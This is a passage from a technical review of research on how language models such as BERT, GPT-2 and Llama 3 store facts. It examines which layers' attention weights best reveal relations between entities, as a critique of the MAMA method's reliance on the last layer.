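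This also changes how to interpret the search for better prompts. For the relation "work location", the prompt "x used to work in y" gave the right answer 11.01% of the time, and "x was born in y" gave it 40.25% of the time. The second prompt is about birthplace rather than workplace, but its typical answers happen to match the dataset's common answers.

Cao and colleagues conclude that models like BERT are not reliable knowledge bases. That seems right, but their results don't show that BERT has stored no facts. In WIKI-UNI, the most common answer to a relation covers only 1.68% of the questions on average, so always giving that answer would score far below BERT's 16.47%. Some of the remaining success may come from cues in the subject's name, such as the Italian-sounding names mentioned earlier, and some probably comes from stored facts.

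Another of their experiments bears directly on MAMA. They put a retrieved passage before each T-REx question and split the results by whether the passage contained the answer:

| Passage | Share of questions | Right without passage | Right with passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer | 45.30% | 34.83% | 64.13% |
| Does not contain the answer | 54.70% | 25.37% | 23.26% |

With the answer masked in the passage, the overall score was still 35.66%, compared with 30.36% without a passage and 41.44% with the full one. Most of the gain over no passage came from passages in which BERT-large could restore the masked word from the words around it. So the model draws heavily on an answer in its input, and a MAMA sentence always contains the answer. But the experiment measures the model's output and does not show what the attention weights do.

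A model can also be inconsistent. *A Review on Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (AlKhamissi, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model may complete "Albert Einstein was born in" and "The hometown of Albert Einstein is" with different cities. A conventional knowledge base would map both prompts to one triple and return one answer.

### Graphs from a model in training

In *Interpreting Language Models Through Knowledge Graph Extraction*, Swamy, Romanou and Jaggi (2021) kept the questions the same while changing the model, so any difference in the answers had to come from the model. They trained a small version of RoBERTa, a BERT-type model, on 15 GB of Wikipedia text and saved it after one, three, five and seven passes through the data. Each saved model filled the blanks in Petroni and colleagues' sentences. A rule-based parser then turned the completed sentences into triples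 without using attention weights.

Swamy and colleagues compared each graph with the one from the fully trained RoBERTa. Their measure, graph edit distance, counts how many nodes and links one must add, delete or replace to turn one graph into the other. On the birthplace sentences, the distance fell from 141.25 after one pass to 135.00, 130.50 and finally 121.50. The extracted graph thus depends on what the model has learned. MAMA lacks this kind of evidence. Applying the attention search to the same saved models would naturally extend the random-weights control.

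However, the distances measure similarity to RoBERTa, whose own answers may be wrong. The distances also depend on the method of calculation. In the main results, the distance from RoBERTa is 16.5 for BERT and 28.5 for DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. In the paper's appendix, a manual calculation on the birthplace data reverses the order, giving 287 for BERT and 272 for DistilBERT.

Much of the early progress was also grammatical. After one pass, the model filled the blank with a word such as "in" or "the" in 23 of 40 new triples from the SQuAD sentences. After three passes, it did so in 9 of 40. One triple changed from (teachers, follow, as curricula) to (teachers, follow, curricula). The graph can therefore improve because the model gets better at language, even if it learns no new facts.

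### Building a graph by questioning the model

Fill-in-the-blank tests need a list of facts to ask about. In *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023) instead started with only an entity's name and had GPT-3 generate facts about it. The model first lists relations that suit the entity, such as "place of birth" for Alan Turing. It then generates the tail entities that complete each relation, and these can serve as new starting points. The prompts contain worked examples about other entities but no text about the entity itself.

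To keep out wrong answers, Cohen and colleagues included examples in which the correct response was "Don't know", chosen from questions that GPT-3 had got wrong. For instance, if the model named the basketball player Klay Thompson when asked for Bill Clinton's children, that question would become a "Don't know" example. They also had the model rephrase each relation and kept only answers it gave to at least two phrasings.

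The resulting graphs had a precision of 82 to 92%. Cohen and colleagues checked many of the triples by hand against web sources and the rest automatically, by looking for the answer near the top of a Google search result. They couldn't measure how many facts the procedure missed (its recall), because no list exists of everything GPT-3 has stored. The "Don't know" option probably raises precision but excludes some facts the model could have produced.

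Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, scaled this up with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They asked the model for triples about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then did the same for every new named entity that appeared in its answers. The process took 27 hours, cost $3,500 and produced GPTKB, a knowledge base of 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities.

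To check accuracy, they gave another language model web search results for a sample of triples. It judged 31% true, 61% plausible, 1% implausible and 7% false. "Plausible" means that the search results neither confirmed nor contradicted the triple, so the true precision could be anywhere in a wide range. The 31% is lower than Cohen and colleagues' 82 to 92% partly because this labelling is stricter and partly because GPTKB includes far more obscure entities. Some of these don't exist, such as "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI", which the model invented to continue a series of characters. The web search could not verify 17% of the sampled entities.

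The prompt also affects how much the model produces. Hu and colleagues told the model roughly how many triples to give, depending on how well known the entity was. In the resulting knowledge base, 860,000 entities have exactly 10 triples, 66,000 have exactly 50, and most others have close to one of these numbers. The size of the knowledge base is therefore a poor measure of how much the model has stored.

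Later versions of GPTKB use the same approach with larger models. For *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) spent $14,000 building a similar collection of 100 million triples from GPT-4.1. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) is smaller, with 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities, but it separates entities that share a name. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes the method, which adds a short description of the entity to each prompt so that a question about Munich the city does not return facts about Munich the film. The city's description is "The capital of the German state of Bavaria", so if the model produces the triple (Munich, capital of, Bavaria), it may have copied it from the prompt, which is the original objection to MAMA on a small scale.

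*GPTKB Studio*, a tool from November 2026, lets users build such a knowledge base from any model they can query, on any topic and in any language. It calls the contents the model's "beliefs", a more careful word than "knowledge" when many triples are unverified. The paper also notes that each of the three large runs so far was done only once, with one model and one starting entity. All of these systems collect the text that a model generates and do not use its attention weights, so they also work with models whose internals are not public.

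Researchers have also begun to move away from triples. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tests stored facts with questions based on 10,000 Wikipedia summaries. It deliberately includes facts that don't fit a simple relation, such as what condition caused a particular person's heart to stop for two hours.

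## Do lower layers carry surface information and upper layers meaning?

BERT's lower layers tend to carry surface information and its upper layers meaning, but this order is looser than the explanation of MAMA's last-layer result requires. Wang and colleagues wrote that attention weights in lower layers contain "low-level linguistic knowledge", which is less relevant to facts. They cited the study of BERT-base by Clark and colleagues and *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* by Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020). Both papers report that attention in the first layers is often very broad. Neither tests which layer is best for facts, and the heads that follow grammar most closely are in the middle of the network.

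Most of the evidence that lower layers carry surface information and upper layers carry meaning comes from hidden states, and the pattern may not hold for attention weights. Hidden states accumulate information from layer to layer, whereas an attention weight belongs to one head in one layer.

### Where BERT's attention goes

Clark and colleagues recorded the attention of all 144 heads of BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of two consecutive paragraphs each. Nine heads put more than half of their attention on a neighbouring token, whatever the text. Four attend to the previous token, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, and five attend to the next token, in layers 1, 2 (two heads), 3 and 6. Such heads are therefore more common in early layers but also occur in later ones.

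Some heads, especially in the lower layers, spread their attention so widely that no word typically receives more than 10% of it. Their output is close to an average of the whole passage.

In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention goes to the separator, a marker that follows each paragraph in BERT's input. Most passages had 128 tokens and two separators, so attention spread evenly across tokens would give the separators only 1.6%. Clark and colleagues suspect that heads attend to the separator when there is nothing relevant to attend to. Heads in the deepest layers favour full stops and commas.

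BERT's training also affects attention in the last layer. One of its two training tasks is to judge whether the second paragraph follows the first, and the model makes this judgement from the vector at the start marker. In the last layer, attention from that marker is very broad, with an entropy of 3.89 nats, the same as attention spread evenly over about 49 tokens. Clark and colleagues attribute this to the marker collecting information from the whole input for the judgement.

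They also measured how much the heads' attention differed on the same tokens. Heads in the same layer were often similar, so it makes sense to ask what a layer's attention does. But none of these patterns shows that the last layer's attention is about meaning.

### Which heads follow grammar?

For grammar, Clark and colleagues used newspaper sentences in which linguists had marked which word each word depends on. In "wrote songs", for instance, "songs" depends on "wrote". They compared each head with a simple rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, using whichever distance worked best for the relation. These are some of their results, with accuracy in per cent:

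| Relation | Example | Layer of the best head | Best head | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | the song | 8 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object | wrote songs | 8 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary | was born | 4 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Possessive | his album | 7 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Object of a preposition | in Minnesota | 9 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifying a noun | folk singer | 4 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
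| Preposition | born in | 7 | 66.7 | 61.8 |
| Subject | Dylan wrote | 8 | 58.5 | 45.5 |

The best heads for all the listed relations are in layers 4 to 9. Some of these heads do little better than the rule. The head for nouns that modify nouns, for example, beats it by only 0.2 points.

No single head covers grammar as a whole. The best one finds the right governing word for 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for a rule that always picks the next word to the right. Clark and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to combine the heads:

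$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\,\alpha^k_{ij} + u_k\,\alpha^k_{ji}\right)$$

Here *p(i | j)* is the probability that word *j* depends on word *i*, and *α* with superscript *k* is the attention weight in head *k*. The classifier learns two numbers for each head, *w* and *u*, one for each direction of attention. It found the right governing word in 61% of cases. A second version reached 77%. It also received GloVe vectors, fixed word vectors from an older method, so that it could rely on different heads for different words.

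Two controls show how much of this comes from BERT's attention. A classifier given the same word vectors and the distance between the words, but no attention weights, reached 58%. The score fell from 77% to 30% when the attention came from a BERT whose layers had random weights.

Unlike MAMA's mean of all layers, the classifier can give a useful head a large weight and ignore a useless one.

Clark and colleagues also tested coreference, finding the earlier phrase that a later one refers to, such as the name that "she" stands for. The best head for this is in layer 5, below the best heads for determiners and direct objects, even though coreference depends more on meaning than those grammatical relations do. It chose a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 27% for picking the nearest mention, 52% for matching the main word of the phrase, and 69% for a system of hand-written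 rules.

### How widely does each head spread its attention?

Ramsauer and colleagues' main result is a proof that attention in a transformer performs the same calculation as retrieval from a type of Hopfield network, a memory that stores patterns and returns those most similar to a query. The network returns something close to a single pattern if one stands out, and roughly the average of the patterns if they are hard to tell apart.

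To see which of these happens in BERT, they counted the smallest number of tokens, *k*, that together receive 90% of a head's attention. In the earlier example with "Dylan wrote songs", the weights 0.665 and 0.245 add up to 0.910, so *k* is 2. They sorted the heads of BERT-base into four classes by their median *k*:

| Tokens needed for 90% of the attention | In a text of 512 tokens | Where these heads are common |
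|---|---|---|
| More than 1/2 of the text | More than 256 | Layer 1 |
| 1/8 to 1/2 | 65 to 256 | Layers 3 to 5 |
| 1/32 to 1/8 | 17 to 64 | Layers 10 to 12 |
| Up to 1/32 | Up to 16 | Layers 6 to 8 |

Attention narrows up to the middle of the network and then widens again. The narrow heads in layers 6 to 8 don't necessarily have the most precise knowledge of language, because those layers also put more than half of their attention on the separator. A head that puts 95% of its attention on one separator has a *k* of 1, however it distributes the remaining 5%.

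Ramsauer and colleagues also tested how much each layer's attention matters. They replaced the weights in one layer at a time with equal weights and measured how well BERT predicted masked words on about 500 texts. The change had almost no effect in the first layer and worsened predictions most in the last layers. They then trained a small BERT in which the first layer's attention followed a fixed pattern over positions, learned in training but independent of the words in the text. It performed about as well as an ordinary small BERT.

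In another training run, most heads began by averaging over many tokens. After about 9,000 training steps, many settled into narrower patterns, while heads in the last layers kept changing. Ramsauer and colleagues hypothesise that these last-layer heads collect the information needed for the task.

This is good evidence that the choice of tokens matters more in the last layers than in the first. But the task in these experiments was to predict masked words, which requires grammar as well as meaning. The classes are based on how many tokens a head draws on, and the experiments do not check whether those tokens reflect grammatical, semantic or factual relations. The paper is also a poor source for the claim that lower layers contain "low-level linguistic knowledge". If equal weights can replace the first layer's attention weights with almost no loss in performance, the original weights probably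 contain little linguistic knowledge of any level.

### Hidden states from surface to meaning

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) describe the order more clearly in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*. They trained probes, small classifiers that test what information a model's internal vectors contain, for ten tasks on the hidden states of BERT-base. Each probe received the start marker's vector from a single layer. They concluded that BERT's lower layers contain surface features, its middle layers grammar and its upper layers meaning.

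Their accuracies, in per cent, allow a closer look:

| Type | What the probe predicts | Best layer | Best accuracy | Accuracy at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Length of the sentence | 3 | 96.2 | 69.5 |
| Surface | Which words it contains | 4 | 69.8 | 49.1 |
| Grammar | Depth of the grammatical tree | 6 | 41.3 | 34.7 |
| Grammar | Sequence of the main phrases | 7 | 84.1 | 76.5 |
| Grammar | Whether the word order was changed | 9 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
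| Meaning | Tense of the main verb | 9 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| Meaning | Singular or plural subject | 6 | 88.1 | 84.0 |
| Meaning | Singular or plural object | 7 | 82.2 | 78.7 |
| Meaning | Whether a noun or verb was replaced at random | 12 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| Meaning | Whether two joined clauses were swapped | 9 | 78.7 | 74.9 |

The surface tasks clearly peak first. The average best layer is 3.5 for surface tasks, 7.3 for grammar and 8.6 for meaning, so grammar and meaning are only about 1.3 layers apart. That gap also depends on how the tasks are grouped. The two singular-or-plural tasks, which peak in layers 6 and 7, are grouped under meaning but could just as well count as grammar, and moving them would widen the gap. The peaks can also be shallow. Accuracy for tense is already 89.8 at layer 6 and stays between 89.5 and 90.0 from layer 9 to layer 12.

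Performance peaks at the last layer on only one of the five meaning tasks. Upper layers seem to lose information as well as gain it. At layer 12, the trained BERT's vectors were 21.4 points worse for predicting sentence length than an untrained BERT's.

The last layer was not the best in Jawahar and colleagues' other experiments either. When they grouped phrases by their vectors, the groups matched grammatical types such as noun phrases best in layer 1. They also tested whether the vector at a masked verb shows if the verb should be singular or plural, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". Layer 8 was best when up to two misleading nouns stood between the subject and the verb, and layer 9 when there were three or four.

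Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used eight tasks and mainly BERT-large, with its 24 layers. Their probes received vectors only from the words in question, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT. They gave a probe the starting vectors, then added one layer at a time and recorded how much its F1 improved. With Δ as the improvement at each layer, they summarised a task by its expected layer:

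$$\bar{E} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{24} \ell \cdot \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{24} \Delta_\ell}$$

The second measure is which layers receive the most weight when a probe uses a weighted mixture of all layers. By both measures, parts of speech come first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference.

An average like this can hide how widely a task is spread across layers. If F1 rose by 10 points at layer 2 and by another 10 at layer 22, the expected layer would be 12, although F1 did not improve at that layer. Tenney and colleagues found that information about grammar was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over most of the network.

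Identifying the semantic relation between two nouns in a sentence is the closest of the eight tasks to MAMA's. On this task, the mixture gave all layers nearly equal weight, and F1 improved gradually across almost the whole network. In some tasks, the last one or two layers lowered the score, which Tenney and colleagues attribute to distracting features. These results on hidden states therefore give no reason to rely on the last layer alone for relations between nouns.

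### Does the order hold?

Tenney and colleagues found that single sentences often depart from the average order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on BERT-base first labelled "toronto" as a place. After they identified Toronto as what was "smoked", the label changed to an organisation, the sports team. Information about the word's role in the sentence was therefore available before the label for its type had settled. Many cases are also easy enough to resolve without a sequence of layers. The probes got 89% of the parts of speech right from the starting vectors, before the first layer.

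In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined both sets of experiments and argued that they do not establish a clear separation between layers.

*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports roughly the same order of tasks in BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, as in the English BERT, and pipeline-like behaviour in a multilingual BERT. But the information for a single task was spread over several layers. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, different distinctions appeared in different layers. The paper recommends combining several or all layers to recover what the model has learned, the opposite of Wang and colleagues' choice. However, this advice concerns hidden states, and a trained combination of them is very different from a plain mean of attention matrices.

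Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that probes can show that information is present but not how the model uses it, and that failing to find information with a probe doesn't prove it is absent.

### Attention in GPT-2

In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) examined attention weights in the smallest GPT-2, which also has 12 layers of 12 heads. On average, 57% of the attention went to the first token of the sentence. They excluded this attention, which they considered uninformative.

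They then measured how much of a head's remaining attention connects words that are grammatically linked:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum \alpha_{ij}\, \text{dep}(i,j)}{\sum \alpha_{ij}}$$

The sums run over all pairs of tokens in 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, and *dep* is 1 if the two tokens are linked and 0 otherwise. Alignment was strongest in the middle layers and peaked around layers 3 to 5.

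The alignment measure can be misleading. The head with the highest alignment, 0.42, is in layer 5 and attends to the previous token almost regardless of the text. Neighbouring tokens have a grammatical link 42% of the time, so the head gets its score without responding to grammar. The fixed-distance rules in Clark and colleagues' study guard against this mistake.

Other results fit Wang and colleagues' explanation better. The five heads that attend most to determiners, such as "the", are all in the first four layers, while the five that attend most to proper nouns are all in the last three. The deepest layers also connect the most distant words. MAMA has to link names, often across several words, so both patterns could help it.

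Vig and Belinkov looked for the sentences that produced the largest weights in each head. In one last-layer head, these weights went from a comma to the place name before it, as in "Marietta, Georgia" and "Amman, Jordan". Vig and Belinkov suggest that the head helps GPT-2 predict the state or country that comes next. Of the attention patterns in these studies, this one comes closest to factual knowledge. But the sentences were chosen for their large weights, and they don't show whether the head contributes to the prediction.

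The example also suggests another reason for the behavior of upper layers. GPT-2's attention often focuses on the words most useful for predicting the next token. BERT was trained on a different task, so its last layer may attend to different words, and these findings can't directly explain a result obtained with BERT.

### Facts in the middle layers of larger models

Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, studied the facts that Llama 3 models store about the first 50 chemical elements. They gave the models prompts such as "The atomic number of Mg is" and trained a linear probe to predict a numerical property of the element from the last token's hidden state after each layer. The probe's accuracy was high in both the middle layers and the last layer.

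The models could not yet express these facts in the middle layers. Lei and Cooper applied the model's output step to the hidden state after each layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, as if the network had ended there. For magnesium, the token "12" entered the 50 most probable tokens only in much later layers. A probe could thus recover the information well before the model was close to producing the answer.

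The last layers can also lose facts that the next token does not require. When Lei and Cooper phrased the prompt as a question, the next token was usually a word such as "The" instead of the number, and the probe's accuracy dropped in the later layers, more so in smaller models. They also trained probes to predict an element's group, its column in the periodic table, from prompts that asked about its atomic number. This worked as well as using prompts about the group itself up to the middle layers, but much less well in later layers.

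Because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, Lei and Cooper also changed hidden states in layer 20 of the 70-billion-parameter model. They replaced an element's vector with one calculated from the other elements and the element's position on a spiral that follows the periodic table. The model then gave an atomic number within 2 of the right one in 72% of cases, compared with 10% when they shuffled the atomic numbers used to build the replacement.

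They looked at attention weights only in a preliminary analysis, but its set-up is close to MAMA's. For each of the 32 layers in the 8-billion-parameter model, they averaged all heads and measured attention from the word "is" at the end of the prompt. In the middle layers, attention concentrated on the names of the element and the property, while they describe it as more evenly distributed in later layers. If the same were true of MAMA's sentences, a middle layer would be the better place to find the words of a fact.

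However, they also report lower entropy in the later layers, except the last, which is puzzling because a more even distribution should have higher entropy. A single token, such as the first, may receive most of the attention, with the rest spread evenly over the others. The analysis used one sentence pattern and two properties, so it is only suggestive.

Other work on hidden states also finds that the last layer is often not the best. *Layer by Layer* (Skean et al., 2025) reports that middle layers can outperform the last layer on tasks that use a model's hidden states. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (Stankevičius and Lukoševičius, 2025) notes that, for BERT-type models, last-layer vectors alone represent sentence meaning worse than much simpler methods do. These results don't contradict MAMA's, because a fact that a probe can find in a middle layer's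 hidden states may leave no trace in that layer's attention weights.

### Is grammar less relevant to facts?

Wang and colleagues' explanation also assumes that linguistic knowledge is of little use for finding facts, which is doubtful when the facts are stated in a sentence. In "Dylan was born in Minnesota", grammatical links alone connect "Dylan" to "Minnesota". "Dylan" is the subject of "born", "in" depends on "born", and "Minnesota" is the object of "in".

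Clark and colleagues' head for objects of prepositions, in layer 9, attends from "in" to "Minnesota", which is the direction that MAMA's left-to-right search needs. If this head gave this link a weight of 0.9 and all other heads gave it nothing, the link's weight would be 0.075 in the mean of layer 9 but only 0.006 in the mean of all layers. The mean of all layers could therefore do badly even if grammar is relevant, because it dilutes useful grammatical links.

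The separator may make this worse. Suppose a head in layer 3 and a head in layer 8 divide their attention among the words in the same proportions, but only the layer 8 head attends to the separator, giving it 60%. A link with a weight of 0.10 in layer 3 then has a weight of 0.04 in layer 8. In a plain mean, the layers with the best grammatical heads would contribute less than an equal share. The size of this effect in MAMA is unknown, because MAMA processes single sentences instead of pairs of paragraphs.

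The two cited papers support a narrower claim than Wang and colleagues made: the first few layers, with their broad and position-based heads, are probably poor sources of relations between words. Including these layers could be enough to make the mean of all layers worse than the last layer. But the papers give no reason to prefer layer 12 over layers 4 to 9, which contain BERT's most accurate grammatical heads.

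## Do other studies also find the last layer best for reading relations?

Two later studies compared single layers of BERT-type models, and only one found the last layer best. Attention between two entities was most useful in layer 12, the last layer, of a biomedical version of BERT, but in layers 4 and 10 of the general BERT. Neither study directly repeats Wang and colleagues' comparison, because both trained classifiers on the attention weights, while MAMA follows the largest weights without any training.

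### Layer 12 in a biomedical BERT

In *Enhancing Biomedical Knowledge Discovery for Diseases*, Theodoropoulos, Coman and colleagues (2024) collected 601 sentences about Rett syndrome and 641 about Alzheimer's disease from the abstracts of medical papers. Three medical experts labelled pairs of entities in each sentence, such as a protein and a disease, as having a positive, negative, complex or no relation. The Rett sentences contain 5,259 labelled pairs.

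The language model was BiomedBERT, which has BERT's design but was trained on medical abstracts. The researchers left the model unchanged and trained a linear classifier to predict from its attention weights whether two entities are related at all. For each head, they averaged the weights from the tokens of one entity to the tokens of the other, separately in each direction. With 12 heads, this gives the classifier 24 numbers per layer, and it can learn a different importance for each.

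On the Rett data, the classifier did best with attention weights from layer 12 alone, better than with weights from all layers. The most informative hidden states came from layers 10 and 11, so the best layer differed between attention and hidden states even within a single model.

Theodoropoulos and colleagues show the scores for single layers only in charts. For comparison, they give F1 scores of 54% for random guessing, about 91% for their best models trained on the whole task, and 92% for human experts. But 54% is a low baseline, because always answering "related" would score about 63%. That is the share of pairs that are related, and this F1 equals the share of right answers because it counts both answers equally.

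The advantage over all layers means different things depending on how they combined the layers. The classifier received "the average attention scores between the two entities across all layers", which could mean one average over the 12 layers or a longer list with separate numbers for every layer. The list is more likely, because they say they followed *Attention Understands Semantic Relations* (Chizhikova, Murzakhmetov and colleagues, 2022), which kept all the weights separate.

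In that case, the classifier had 288 inputs, including the 24 from layer 12. It could have ignored the other 264, so its best fit to the training data could not have been worse than with layer 12 alone. A lower score on new sentences would then be a sign of overfitting, or learning accidental patterns in the training examples. It would not show that layers 1 to 11 lack information about relations.

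The experiment also doesn't control for the distance between entities. Related entities may tend to be closer together, and some heads attend to nearby words whatever the text. A LessWrong post on *mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models* shows why such controls matter. It describes an attempt to read regulatory links between genes from attention, where trivial baselines already explained the signal.

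### Words that both entities attend to

The words that express a relation often attract attention from both entities. To find them, one can multiply the two entities' attention weights word by word and rescale the products so that they add up to 1:

$$L_j = \frac{a_1(j)\, a_2(j)}{\sum_k a_1(k)\, a_2(k)}$$

Here *a₁(j)* and *a₂(j)* are the weights that the two entities give to word *j*. With invented weights for "Dylan was born in Minnesota", the calculation is:

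| Word | Weight from "Dylan" | Weight from "Minnesota" | Product | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| was | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| born | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| in | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Minnesota | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

In the 2024 study, this calculation used only the last layer. The products served as weights for averaging the hidden states of the words, and a classifier predicted the type of relation from that average. Here the researchers trained the language model together with the classifier. They also tried BioGPT, a GPT-type model trained on medical abstracts. The table compares this method with one that uses the hidden states of markers placed before each entity (F1 in per cent, four possible labels):

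| Data | Model | Entity markers | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rett syndrome | BiomedBERT | 74.5 | 74.0 |
| Rett syndrome | BioGPT | 72.2 | 66.5 |
| Alzheimer's disease | BiomedBERT | 77.6 | 77.1 |
| Alzheimer's disease | BioGPT | 76.0 | 71.7 |

Shared words worked almost as well as markers in BiomedBERT, but they worked clearly worse in BioGPT. A likely reason is that the attention mask in a GPT-type model sets the first-mentioned entity's weight on every later word to zero, so the products for those words are also zero. In the example, "born" and "in" would drop out, although they express the relation. A method of reading last-layer attention that works in BERT may therefore fail in a GPT-type model, regardless of which layer is best.

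Theodoropoulos, Coman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduction of Supervision for Biomedical Knowledge Discovery*, built methods from the same formula that need no labelled relations. These average the heads of one layer, as MAMA does, but let the user choose the layer. The simplest method reports a relation if the largest value of *L* reaches a threshold. In the example, "born" has a value of 0.69, whereas even attention would give every word 0.20. Another method measures how far the whole distribution is from even, since several words may express the relation together.

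### Layers 4 and 10 in the general BERT

Chizhikova and colleagues included the relation word, which makes their study closer to MAMA in one respect. For example, they took the triple (Russia, capital, Moscow) from "Moscow is the capital of Russia". Each of BERT's 144 heads has six attention weights between the three words, counting both directions, which gives 864 weights per triple. When a word had several tokens, they averaged the weights of those tokens.

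They left BERT unchanged and trained one logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell real triples from random combinations of words in the same sentence, and another to choose among 95 Wikidata relations. They took the sentences from T-REx, the collection of Wikipedia text that Petroni and colleagues also used, and kept only triples whose relation appears as a word in the sentence.

| Task | Measure | Trained BERT | BERT with random weights |
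|---|---|---|---|
| Real or random triple | Accuracy | 90.2% | 49.8% |
| Which of 95 relations | F1 | 86.3% | 1.8% |

The random-weights control, which MAMA lacks, shows that the information comes from BERT's training, but it can't rule out that the classifiers relied partly on word distance, because an untrained BERT has not learned to attend to neighbouring words.

Chizhikova and colleagues compared the 12 layers by keeping the weights of one layer at a time and setting the rest to zero. Layers 4 and 10 stood out both for finding triples and for naming their relation. They report that the first layers were more informative than the last ones. They conclude that a method without training should not neglect any layer and suggest that this could improve MAMA, but they did not test MAMA with other layers.

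The paper does not state whether the classifiers were retrained for each layer. Without retraining, a layer could score badly just because the classifier had learned to take the same information from another layer.

Hidden states followed the same pattern, but this adds little support because their F1 was above 99% in every layer, leaving less than one point between layers. The hidden state of "capital" probably still identifies the word, which is almost enough to identify the relation. Attention weights don't contain the word itself, so the task is harder and comparing layers is more useful.

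High scores on selected triples also didn't carry over to ordinary text. When the system had to find the triples itself, its F1 was 31.2% on T-REx and 20.8% on DocRED, another collection of Wikipedia text. Sentences of 20 to 40 tokens had 841 candidate triples on average, so even a small error rate produces many false triples. MAMA evaluates fewer candidates because it searches only for the best paths between two noun phrases.

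### Why might the two studies disagree?

The biomedical classifier received only the weights between the two entities, and Chizhikova and colleagues found that these were not the most useful. They tried all 63 combinations of the six kinds of weight. Using all six worked best, and combinations that included the relation word did better than those without it. If both entities are people, for example, the weights between their names can hardly show whether one is the other's mother or spouse.

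The tasks differ too. Two entities may attend to each other in the last layer because they are related in some way, while an earlier layer connects each to the word that names the relation. MAMA has to find that word, so Chizhikova and colleagues' results are more relevant to its choice of layer. But the studies also used different models and texts, and no experiment has changed only one of these factors.

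### Llama 3 and Qwen3

In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) studied three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 billion. They blanked out both entities in a sentence and had the model repeat it with the blanks filled in. They read the model's internals just before it wrote the second entity. In one example, the sentence mentions the actor Jackie Shroff, and the model should next name his child, Tiger Shroff. Unlike in MAMA, the second entity is not in the text, so the model has to supply it.

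They trained linear probes to recognise the relation, without changing the models. The best input was each head's contribution to the hidden state, which includes the value vectors as well as the attention weights. For each relation, they selected the 3,000 most useful numbers from these contributions, without restricting the choice to one layer. These are the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B when the probe had to tell five relations apart:

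| Input to the probe | Five examples per relation | One example per relation |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions of separate heads | 91.1% | 42.8% |
| Combined output of all heads | 86.8% | 58.9% |
| Contributions of separate heads, from the first entity only | 64.6% | 28.8% |

Accuracy fell by more than 26 points, even with five examples, when the input was limited to what the heads take from the last token of the first entity. Much of the information about the relation therefore comes from other words, as in Chizhikova and colleagues' study.

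Popovič and Färber also calculated how much each word contributed to the probe's decision and compared this with the average attention weights. In a sentence about a bridge over a river, the words with the largest contributions included "crosses" and "bridge". In the examples they looked through, contributions picked out the relevant words more often than attention weights did. For one set of charts, they had to leave the first token out of the colour scale for attention because its weight was always much larger than the others.

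This comparison relies on inspecting examples, and it explains the probe's decisions rather than the model's. The charts show attention layer by layer, but the study does not rank the layers by how well their attention weights reveal relations. For current large models, the closest evidence is still Lei and Cooper's preliminary analysis, which favours the middle layers of Llama 3.

### Why can one layer beat the mean of all layers?

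If the other 11 layers gave every word the same weight, averaging them with layer 12 would shrink the differences between words but keep their order. MAMA's search would choose the same words, although more triples might fall below its fixed score threshold. Averaging therefore changes the choice of words only if the other layers give some words more weight than others.

Suppose the search has reached "Dylan" and has to choose between "was" and "born". Layer 12 prefers "born", but layer 2 attends mainly to the next word:

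| Layer | Weight on "was" | Weight on "born" | Word chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.30 | born |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.05 | was |
| Mean of both | 0.35 | 0.175 | was |

Layer 2 dominates the plain mean because its weights are more extreme, not because it is more reliable. A trained classifier could learn to ignore layer 2's tendency to attend to the next word, but a plain mean includes it regardless.

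Averaging also has an advantage, since random errors in different layers partly cancel out. To see when this is enough, suppose that *k* of *L* layers separate right links from wrong ones equally well and the rest don't separate them at all. Suppose also that all layers have errors of the same size, with a correlation of ρ between any two layers. The signal-to-noise ratio of the mean, divided by that of one good layer, is then

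$$\frac{k}{\sqrt{L\,(1 + (L-1)\rho)}}$$

The mean is better if this ratio is above 1. With 12 layers and independent errors, the denominator is 3.46, so four good layers are enough. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the denominator is 8.83 and it takes nine good layers. Errors in BERT's layers are probably correlated, because each layer builds on the hidden states of the one before. The last layer could therefore beat the mean even if seven other layers were just as good.

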